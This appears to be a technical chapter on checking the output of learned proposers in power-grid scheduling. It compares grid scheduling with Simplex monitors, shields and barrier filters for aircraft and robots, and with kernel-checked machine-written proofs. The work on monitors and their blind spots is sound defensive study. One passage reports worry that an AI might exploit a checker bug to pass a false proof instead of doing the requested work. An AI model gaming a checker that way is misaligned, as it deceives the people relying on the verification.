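An engineer can find such dependencies by working backwards from the command sent to a power station. The engineer lists every number and rule that the checker reads and traces each one back to a meter, a document, a person's decision or a trained model. For each trained model, the engineer should record which errors would let an unsafe schedule through and which other test would catch them.

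| Input | How learning can enter | Error that lets an unsafe schedule pass | Test that doesn't rely on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A network predicts demand, wind or sun | Demand too low or wind too high | Compare with a separate forecast; hold reserve based on past errors |
| State estimate | A network turns readings into voltages and flows | A flow below its true value | Put the estimate into the power-flow equations and compare with the raw readings |
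| Line rating | A model predicts cooling from the weather | Rating too high | Measure the line's temperature or sag |
| Failure list | A model drops failures it ranks as harmless | A dangerous failure missing | Simulate the full list after the solve |
| Stability limit | A network becomes a constraint | An unstable point classed as stable | Simulate the finished schedule over time |

A checker can make some learned inputs harmless. For example, if it uses the lower of a learned line rating and a trusted fixed one, the learned value can only tighten the limit. The operator then gives up the extra capacity that a learned rating might have allowed on cool days. This method doesn't work for demand forecasts, because forecasting too high or too low can cause problems.

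A learned input can also make the guarantee depend indirectly on the proposer. Designers usually calibrate an estimate's error range on data from past operation under a particular proposer. Wan and colleagues point out that this range may not hold under another proposer. If the old proposer always kept two southern plants running, for example, nobody knows how accurate the estimate is with both off. Replacing the proposer would then require a new calibration, even though the checker's code has not changed.

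### Two states that look alike

Even a well-calibrated estimate can't separate two states that produce nearly the same readings. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any checker can do about this. Take one state in which a proposed action is safe and another in which it is unsafe, and define three numbers:

- α is the highest permitted probability of accepting an unsafe action in the bad state.
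- β is the probability of refusing the proposed action in the good state, where it is safe.
- δ measures how well the available readings distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference that the change of state can make to the probability of any event that depends on the readings, so it is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

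The proof starts from the bad state, where the checker accepts the action with probability at most α. Moving to the good state can raise that probability by at most δ, because the checker's decision depends only on the readings. The probability of acceptance in the good state, 1 − β, is therefore at most α + δ.

In the two-generator example, the two states are a healthy unit A, which can deliver 80 MW, and a faulty unit A, which can deliver 70 MW. The proposal is 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B. Suppose the only evidence is a temperature reading, and the fault shifts it by a quarter of a standard deviation. Then δ is about 0.1. If the operator permits a risk of 0.01, the checker can accept the proposal at most 11% of the time when A is healthy.

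The 11% is an upper bound. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the best possible test accepts the safe dispatch only 1.9% of the time. With 100 independent readings, δ rises to 0.79 and the best test accepts the safe dispatch 57% of the time. But if the fault has no effect on any reading, δ stays at zero however many readings the operator takes, and the checker can accept the safe dispatch at most 1% of the time.

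Wan and colleagues describe three solutions, one of which is to rule out the bad state in advance. For example, if the owner of plant A tests it at full output in the morning, and engineers show that this type of fault takes days to develop, the checker no longer has to allow for that state.

Alternatively, the operator can use only actions that are safe in both states. A dispatch of 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B works whether or not A is faulty. It costs $2,300 an hour instead of $2,200, so not knowing A's condition costs $100 an hour. With this approach, better sensors save money without changing the level of safety.

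If no action is safe in both states, the system has to use the fallback. For example, if demand is 135 MW and A is faulty, the two units can supply only 130 MW. The fallback might be an agreement with a factory to use 5 MW less. These three options are the only ones if the checker must ensure safety in every state it can't rule out, but an operator who accepts a small risk has others.

### A verified checker with a missing rule

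People write the rules that a checker enforces, usually from other documents. This step is hard to audit on a power grid but easier to audit in computer access control, where researchers can enumerate every possible request. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, examined systems in which a learned model decides, for example, whether an employee may open a document. A small trusted program, the shield, overrides the model whenever a request matches a case on a hand-written list of forbidden requests. Engineers can prove that the shield enforces the list, but that proof doesn't show that the list is correct.

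One study used five public access policies, each with a prose description and a set of formal rules. One author turned the restrictions in the prose into entries for the forbidden list. Three language models then did the same without seeing the formal rules. A program compared every entry with every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy.

Of the entries that faithfully copied a sentence containing an explicit restriction, 16 of the author's 23 and 63 of the language models' 109 blocked requests that the policy allows. In one policy, for instance, one rule lets only the sales department send, view or search invoices, but another lets auditors read them. A different rule allowed about 97% of the wrongly blocked requests. On the two largest policies, the unchecked lists would have refused between 16% and 78% of all permitted requests.

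Most of the measured errors were therefore on the safe side. The study also found that 12 of the language models' 113 entries matched no request and so had no effect. One sentence restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. An entry like this looks like a safeguard but blocks nothing, so it will always pass a test for wrongly blocked requests.

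The evidence about missing rules comes partly from the shield's design. If a request isn't on the list, the shield passes on the model's decision unchanged, so it can't reduce errors on those requests. In a test with a synthetic policy, the model granted 27.6% of the forbidden requests that the list had left out, and this figure was exactly the same with and without the shield in all 20 runs. On one of the real policies, the model still granted 16.4% of all forbidden requests when the shield had a list with no wrong entries. (The researchers had added errors to the model's training data, so these rates are not estimates for a real system.)

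A grid checker with no voltage constraint could approve a schedule that breaks a voltage limit, even if all of its code had been formally verified.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The outage affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. No learned proposer was involved, but the operator's approved schedule depended on an assumption about power stations that turned out to be wrong.

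The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the first European blackout from excessive voltage and finds no single cause. Many power stations hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnects, that absorption stops and the voltage rises, which can cause another to disconnect.

Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten plants that could regulate voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) said it calculated the schedule "always assuming that all groups comply" with the regulations. On the evening before the blackout, one of the two plants meant to control voltage in the southwest became unavailable. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) finds that the operator did not schedule a replacement for the next morning and afternoon, which left fewer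 large voltage-controlling plants running than at any other time that year. Two utilities that own Spanish power stations, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

The voltage-control rule was weak. A plant complied if it met its requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in an hour, so it could miss three out of twelve. If ten plants each met the requirement exactly 75% of the time, independently, all ten would meet it at once only 5.6% of the time. The panel found that several large plants fell short of even the 75% threshold. The rules also set no standard for how plants should respond to fast changes and no financial penalty for failing to comply. It was therefore optimistic to assume that every plant complied, and even full compliance would not have ensured steady voltage control.

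The voltage limit was also a problem. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage. A grid state at the limit could therefore pass the voltage check even though any further rise might disconnect generators.

The first large loss happened where a check of the main network would have missed it. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that the voltage on the transformer's 400 kV side was below 418 kV, well within the limit. The operator infers that the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough, leaving the voltage too high on its 220 kV side. Over the next 21 seconds, another 1,655 MW disconnected in two waves. Spain and Portugal then lost synchronism with the rest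 of Europe, and the system collapsed at 12:33:24.

Wind and solar plants made the voltage harder to control because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Just before the first trip, large renewable plants had reduced their output by about 500 MW. At the strongest ratio EPRI reports, this would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption when the grid needed more. A linear power-flow model can't represent this effect, although none of these accounts attributes the blackout to such a model.

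Red Eléctrica counts twelve failures in the sequence, while operators normally design a grid to withstand any single failure. That count makes the event seem less foreseeable than it was, because many of the failures were not independent. Each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next more likely. A failure list can include a chain like this only if the simulation used to produce it models the settings at which generators disconnect.

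The parties disagree about who was responsible. The utilities' association AELEC said that its members had complied and that the operator chose not to run other available plants (Insurance Journal, *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage*, 2025). The European panel did not assign liability, but its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports the view that the grid had too little effective voltage control that day.

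A 2023 blackout in Brazil is an example of model error. EPRI reports that the operator's real-time tools did not accurately model the inverters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid, so the operator was unaware of the risk. The loss of a single 500 kV line started a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to simulate the finished schedule with the full alternating-current equations, both as planned and after each failure on the list. This would catch the line carrying 103 megavolt-amperes in the earlier example. The simulation should use a separate program and, as far as possible, separate data. The Spanish schedule could have passed again in a simulation based on the assumption that every plant would control voltage as required.

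It is safer to model each plant by its past metered output. A fast cascade also requires a simulation that models the grid in steps of a fraction of a second. EPRI lists what such a model may need, including generator controls, protection settings, transformer adjustments and the combined behaviour of small generators. Rooftop solar panels are particularly hard to model because grid operators often can't monitor them.

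The operator has to repeat the study when conditions change. On the morning of the blackout, staff in Spain carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Control-room tools commonly run every five or ten minutes, so a quick series of actions can take the grid into a state that nobody has simulated.

Margins protect against errors whose size the operator can estimate, such as forecast errors. When several quantities are uncertain, the margins have to cover all of them together. In an example from Wan and colleagues with 13 quantities, a joint 95% range requires each margin to be 2.89 standard deviations instead of 1.96. For a demand forecast with a standard deviation of 2 MW, this increases the margin from 3.9 to 5.8 MW. A larger margin costs money every day, and it can't make up for a missing constraint.

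Using separate data sources for the proposer and the checker reduces the chance that both make the same mistake. A second demand forecast is most useful if it comes from a different method and a different weather service, since two models trained on the same records will probably fail on the same unusual days. When the forecasts disagree, the operator can require a schedule that works under both.

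The rules need their own review, and engineers can adapt both tests from the access-control study for a grid. They can run a hostile proposer against the checker and simulate the schedules that the checker accepts to see whether any are unsafe. They can also confirm that each rule rejects at least one schedule. A limit attached to a misspelled line name would fail this test. A directed search works better than random sampling, which can miss rare errors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that if a rule is wrong for 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing all 400.

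Near misses provide real test cases for the checker. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltages in southwestern Spain rose above 435 kV and in places above 440 kV, and protection equipment disconnected some users of the transmission grid. EPRI notes that nobody has published a comprehensive report on that event. An operator can run the checker on the recorded conditions from such a day. If the checker approves the schedule that led to the disconnections, at least one of its inputs or rules needs correcting.

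## Comparison with safety monitors in aircraft, robots and learned control

Since the 1990s, control engineers have put trusted checks around controllers that they could not verify. An aircraft or robot keeps moving while the check runs, a problem that a grid scheduler largely avoids. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same approach for vehicles and robots that rely on large language and vision models.

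### Switching while recovery is still possible

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The proposer is a high-performance "advanced controller" that nobody has verified. The fallback is a simpler "baseline controller" that engineers have proved safe. The checker, or "decision module", chooses between them at every step:

1. The proposer suggests a command.
2. The checker predicts the state that this command would lead to.
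3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.

The states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe form the recoverable set, R. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows state s after action a, and b(s) for the fallback's action in state s. R is then the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

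if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R.

A machine that starts in R therefore stays in R, because at each step it runs either a command checked to keep it in R or the fallback, which also keeps it there.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, applies this to a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that can slow it by 1.6 m/s every second. From top speed it needs 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop. The rover must stay at least 0.2 m from every obstacle. If the checker waits until the rover reaches that boundary at full speed, the rover will have reached the obstacle by the time it stops. To be recoverable at full speed, the rover must be at least 0.41 m away, which covers 0.2 m for braking, the 0.2 m it must keep clear, and 0.01 m for blind spots between its sensors. At half speed it needs only 0.26 m. At full speed the rover covers 0.08 m in each 0.1-second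 step, so the checker has to reject a command to drive straight on once the distance is below 0.49 m.

The boundary is even more misleading in the second example, an artificial pancreas. The pump can add insulin but cannot remove it, so the fallback can only switch the pump off. A dose may therefore be unrecoverable even if the patient's blood sugar is normal when the pump delivers it.

The time between checks matters too. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover to verify a Simplex design for a vehicle approaching a wall. They assumed nothing about the advanced controller except a limit on its acceleration. While working on the proof, they found how often the monitor had to sample, since the vehicle can move towards the wall between samples.

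Early Simplex designs left the fallback in control until a person re-enabled the proposer. Phan and colleagues' design returns control automatically, but only when the rover is at least 0.81 m from any obstacle. The gap between 0.49 and 0.81 m prevents rapid switching back and forth. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues prove similar rules for drones. In one of their examples, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft and resumes its flight once the aircraft has passed.

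### Storing a backup plan

Proving that a fallback works from every state in R can be very hard, especially if the fallback is itself an optimizer or a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking a specific plan at each step:

1. The proposer suggests one command.
2. An untrusted planner adds further commands that should bring the machine to a condition it can hold indefinitely.
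3. The checker simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the one in storage. If not, the old one stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command in storage, and the rest remain as the backup.

The system must start with one safe sequence of commands. After that, the checker replaces a safe sequence only with another safe one, and the remaining commands in a safe sequence are still safe after the machine executes the first. The machine therefore always has a safe sequence to follow, even if both the proposer and the planner are wrong. If the checker runs out of time, the machine follows the stored sequence.

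They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, on course to collide in the middle. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft at a time. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
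|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft more than three times as far apart as necessary. The check let the aircraft fly closer to their intended straight lines.

The checker and the simulated aircraft apparently shared one flight model, so the test could not reveal errors in that model. A real system would also need faster hardware or a simpler model. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between decisions, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

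A check can also keep every machine safe but prevent them from completing their task. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of robots crossing a circle. If any two robots' paths conflicted, the checker rejected the joint plan, and all the robots reverted to stored commands that steered them out of the circle. With 12 robots, an average of 8% reached their goals, and with 13 or more, none did. The spread of the results suggests that in any one run, either all the robots arrived or none did.

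The solution replaces one robot's commands at a time with its stored commands, checks the combined plan after each replacement, and stops as soon as the plan passes. In the worst case, this ends with the full stored plan, which is already known to be safe. The share of robots that arrived rose to 99% with 12 robots and 94% with 13, but fell to 59% with 16.

### Limiting the choice of actions

A shield lists the permitted actions for each state, and a learned policy must choose from that list. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that a shield must not change the policy's choice if it is on the list. For a generator that has to run for six hours after starting, the list would omit "off" until the six hours were over.

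*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a simple game where a character crosses slippery ground beside lava. With a shield, the learned player earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without one, it learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so a good score was not evidence of safe behaviour.

When an action's outcome is uncertain, the designer has to set a risk limit and estimate the actual risk. Suppose the limit is a 2% chance of slipping, and a robot has slipped once in 100 attempts. The estimate of 1% would permit the action, but at 95% confidence the true risk could be as high as 4.7%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields based on such single estimates can allow violations. It uses sets of possible probabilities instead and proves that, within the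 resulting model, its shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one. An earlier method that accounted for the same kind of uncertainty was safe but blocked more than necessary.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to a fallback usually interrupts the task, because, as *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) notes, the backup controller tends to be less efficient at it. A filter based on a control barrier function adjusts the proposed command instead. The barrier function h measures the margin of safety and is positive inside the safe region. The filter chooses the command u closest to the requested one, subject to

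rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The margin may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. The designer chooses the constant α.

Take a vehicle 10 m from a wall, with h as the distance to the wall and α = 0.5 per second. The distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so the rule becomes

speed ≤ 0.5 × distance.

At 10 m from the wall, the limit is 5 m/s. If the proposer proposes 8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 5 m/s, the closest permitted speed. It would leave a proposal of 3 m/s unchanged. If the proposer keeps proposing 8 m/s, the vehicle keeps approaching the wall but never reaches it. It is 6.1 m away after one second, when the limit is 3.0 m/s, and 3.7 m away after two.

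This result depends on frequent checks. If the vehicle held 5 m/s for two seconds without another check, it would hit the wall. The example also assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. A real vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2.5 m/s every second, needs 12.8 m to stop. At 10 m from the wall it is already outside the recoverable set, so the filter would have to act earlier.

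A larger α means fewer interventions but requires harder braking. With α = 1, the limit at 10 m is 10 m/s, so the requested 8 m/s is allowed. But a vehicle following that limit would have to slow by 10 m/s per second there, which is about the most a car can manage on a dry road. With α = 0.5, it would have to slow by only 2.5 m/s per second.

### Tests in the air and in orbit

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of a barrier-based controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Over five flights in September 2024, their system supervised a human pilot in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

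Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive.

λ is close to zero far from a limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. Setting λ this way avoids solving an optimization problem at every step, but the result is not necessarily the safe command closest to the pilot's.

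The aircraft completed all 14 test points. It stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both. The measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the commanded g-force, and its simplified model of the aircraft's response did not include the overshoot. Setting the filter's limit slightly below 4 g would have allowed for this.

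The filter also intervened needlessly. It began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Shifting control to the backup more strongly near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

The guarantee is meant to hold whoever or whatever proposes the actions, so a pilot ordered to break the limits tests it better than a well-behaved AI would have, although a computer could search for weaknesses more thoroughly. Even if the tests were independent, 14 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof and the accuracy of the flight model.

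*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a small satellite that did use a learned controller. The controller, a neural network, had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor no longer met the pointing requirement. A separate program monitoring the network's internal activity predicted this decline from about 900 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues leave the safety filter's performance to a later paper, so the published results show that the network behaved well but do not show that a check would have stopped unsafe behavior.

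Such tests are rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reviewed 203 papers on controllers trained by trial and error. Only three reported results from orbit, and those three covered two demonstrations.

### Training with the check in place

A learned controller can adapt to its checker in ways that make its own choices safer or less safe. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, they replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the controller only on the replacement. In the other, they kept the unrecoverable action as a training example with a large penalty, then used safe actions to end that run. They tested the controllers without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained on replacements chose an unrecoverable action in every test, while those trained with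 penalties never did. The result was the same for two training algorithms. The first group probably failed because it never learned that its own choices were bad.

This dependence matters less if the check is always on, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that train with the filter they will use in service and learn to avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. A filter that also blocks safe actions would presumably still reduce performance.

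Retraining can also make interventions rarer. Phan and colleagues continued to train the rover's controller whenever the fallback was driving. The controller then proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and the rover reached the target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### How grid scheduling differs

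| | Safety monitors | Grid scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 0.1 seconds for the rover; two seconds for the simulated F-16s | Five minutes for PJM's real-time runs; 20 minutes for a day-ahead solve at MISO in 2015 |
| Safe fallback | Often ready at once, such as braking or turning | Usually needs a new solve, which may be late or find no feasible schedule |
| What the check covers | The next command and a path back to safety | A whole day in the day-ahead market, but possibly a single interval in real time |
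| Whether the learned part adapts to the check | Often, through training with the check in place | Seldom; most proposers learn from past schedules |

The fallback is the most important difference. A rover can stop, but a grid operator who stops every generator causes the blackout they were trying to prevent. Aircraft can't stop either, so the initial backup plan in the F-16 study was to fly in circles forever, which is safe only in a model that ignores fuel. A grid schedule goes out of date much sooner because demand changes every hour.

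Fast control of microgrids, which are small local power systems, is closer to the aircraft case. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022) added a Simplex switch to a neural network controller for a microgrid. They used a barrier function to calculate when to switch, and the microgrid remained safe when they attacked the neural network.

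### What grid designers could borrow

The most useful idea is to test whether a real-time dispatch is recoverable. In the two-generator example, unit A can supply up to 80 MW and unit B up to 60 MW. Demand is now 100 MW and will reach 140 MW in an hour, and B can raise its output by only 30 MW an hour. The cheapest dispatch now, 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, satisfies every current limit. But in an hour B can supply at most 50 MW, which leaves the grid 10 MW short. A dispatch of 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B costs $100 an hour more but can meet the later demand. A check that includes demand an hour ahead would reject the first dispatch and accept the second.

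An operator that stores a complete backup schedule could also adopt the Black-Box Simplex rule and replace it only with another schedule that has passed the check. The proof that a safe plan always remains requires the stored plan to work under every disturbance in the model. For a grid, those disturbances are a range of demand levels and plant failures, so the schedule needs enough reserve to cover them. If a new forecast falls outside that range, the operator has to check the stored schedule again.

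When a proposal fails, the system could replace only the part that causes the problem, as with the robots. If one line is overloaded, it might restore the backup schedule for a few nearby plants and keep the rest of the proposal. It would have to recheck the whole grid after each change.

A shield works well for rules that apply to one generator at a time, such as the minimum running times that some of Za'ter and colleagues' raw schedules violated. It is less practical for line limits, because whether one generator may switch off depends on how all the others are running.

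Grid designers could also penalize the proposer during training for each rejected schedule. Pramita and O'Sullivan's practised policy benefited from similar training. But such training also rewards schedules that the checker accepts by mistake, which is another reason to simulate accepted schedules separately.

Smooth blending can be used for altitude commands, because a mixture of two is another altitude command, but not for on-off decisions, because a generator cannot be half on. Finding the feasible schedule closest to a proposal is itself a mixed-integer program, and that schedule may be expensive to run.

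Staying close to the proposal may also be the wrong goal in a market. On an aircraft it leaves the pilot with as much control as safety allows, but in an electricity auction it would keep the proposer's choice of which companies' plants run as intact as possible.

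## Comparison with machine-written proofs and software

Mathematicians and programmers now use the same division of labour on a large scale. An AI writes a proof or a program, and a much smaller program checks it. The problem does not change while the check runs and there is often no deadline, so most of the difficulty is in specifying what the checker should confirm.

### A proof that nobody had to read

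On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), he published a four-page note instead of a paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

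A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, both written as code. The proof justifies each step, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Here Claude proposed the proof and the kernel checked it. The proof served as a certificate, as dual prices do for a linear program.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any invalid step they make up, and they have to try again. Retries are harmless, as they are with a deterministic check of a schedule, unless a false proof passes because of a bug in the checker's kernel.

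The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
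3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. A third checker reached its step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. A grid operator whose checker reached its step limit a minute before the market deadline would not have time to raise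 the limit and rerun the check.

Several checkers are safer than one because a false proof has to get past all of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen one do so without explicit instructions, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche was one of two verified checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

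None of this required anyone to understand Alpöge's argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks, which finished on 21 November with no errors. Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account had reached 265 pages by the next day and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean proof does not depend on these gaps in the explanation.

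### The part that people still have to read

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but it cannot tell whether the statement means what its readers think. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short. Written out in words, it is:

*for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

A number theorist can check the formal statement in a minute. It includes the condition s ≠ 1 because ζ has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

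Small slips can change a statement completely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and the kernel would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have an easy and valid proof.

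A valid proof may also establish a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that the code for about 38 of those did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader could wrongly assume that it did.

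Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. A machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. Grid operators have no such evidence for their data, because a mistake can make a schedule easier to find, as when someone enters a line's limit as 700 MW instead of 70.

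### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

For software, the statement to be proved describes what a program does when it runs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that run a library on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸ different inputs of just 16 bytes. The project turned each test into a statement about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which can be written as

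*for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.*

Claude proved this for 239 test programs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that it produced 180 million lines of proof. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

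The guarantee has narrow limits:

- Each program runs in a single thread, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when threads interfere with one another.
- The proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Most servers and phones use other processors, and the same source code compiles to different instructions there.
- They cover only the parts of a library that the test program calls.
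- An input of 64 MB or more is outside the statement.

The property also does not guarantee that the output is correct. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, because the library would never crash. Ruling that out requires proving a stronger property. OpenNET reports that Claude proved one in a separate case, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib format follows the published standard.

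Claude also found and fixed bugs, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. When a library needed such a fix, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so users of the old version are not protected until they update. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes from a longer list. This doesn't weaken the proofs, but it does mean that similar efforts elsewhere should not be expected to succeed on every program.

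A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) took on a more ambitious statement and proved security properties of the reference implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a formal description of the processor that readers have to trust. That is about 250 lines of checked proof for every trusted line, but the trusted part is still the length of a long book, and people had to guide and approve the specifications.

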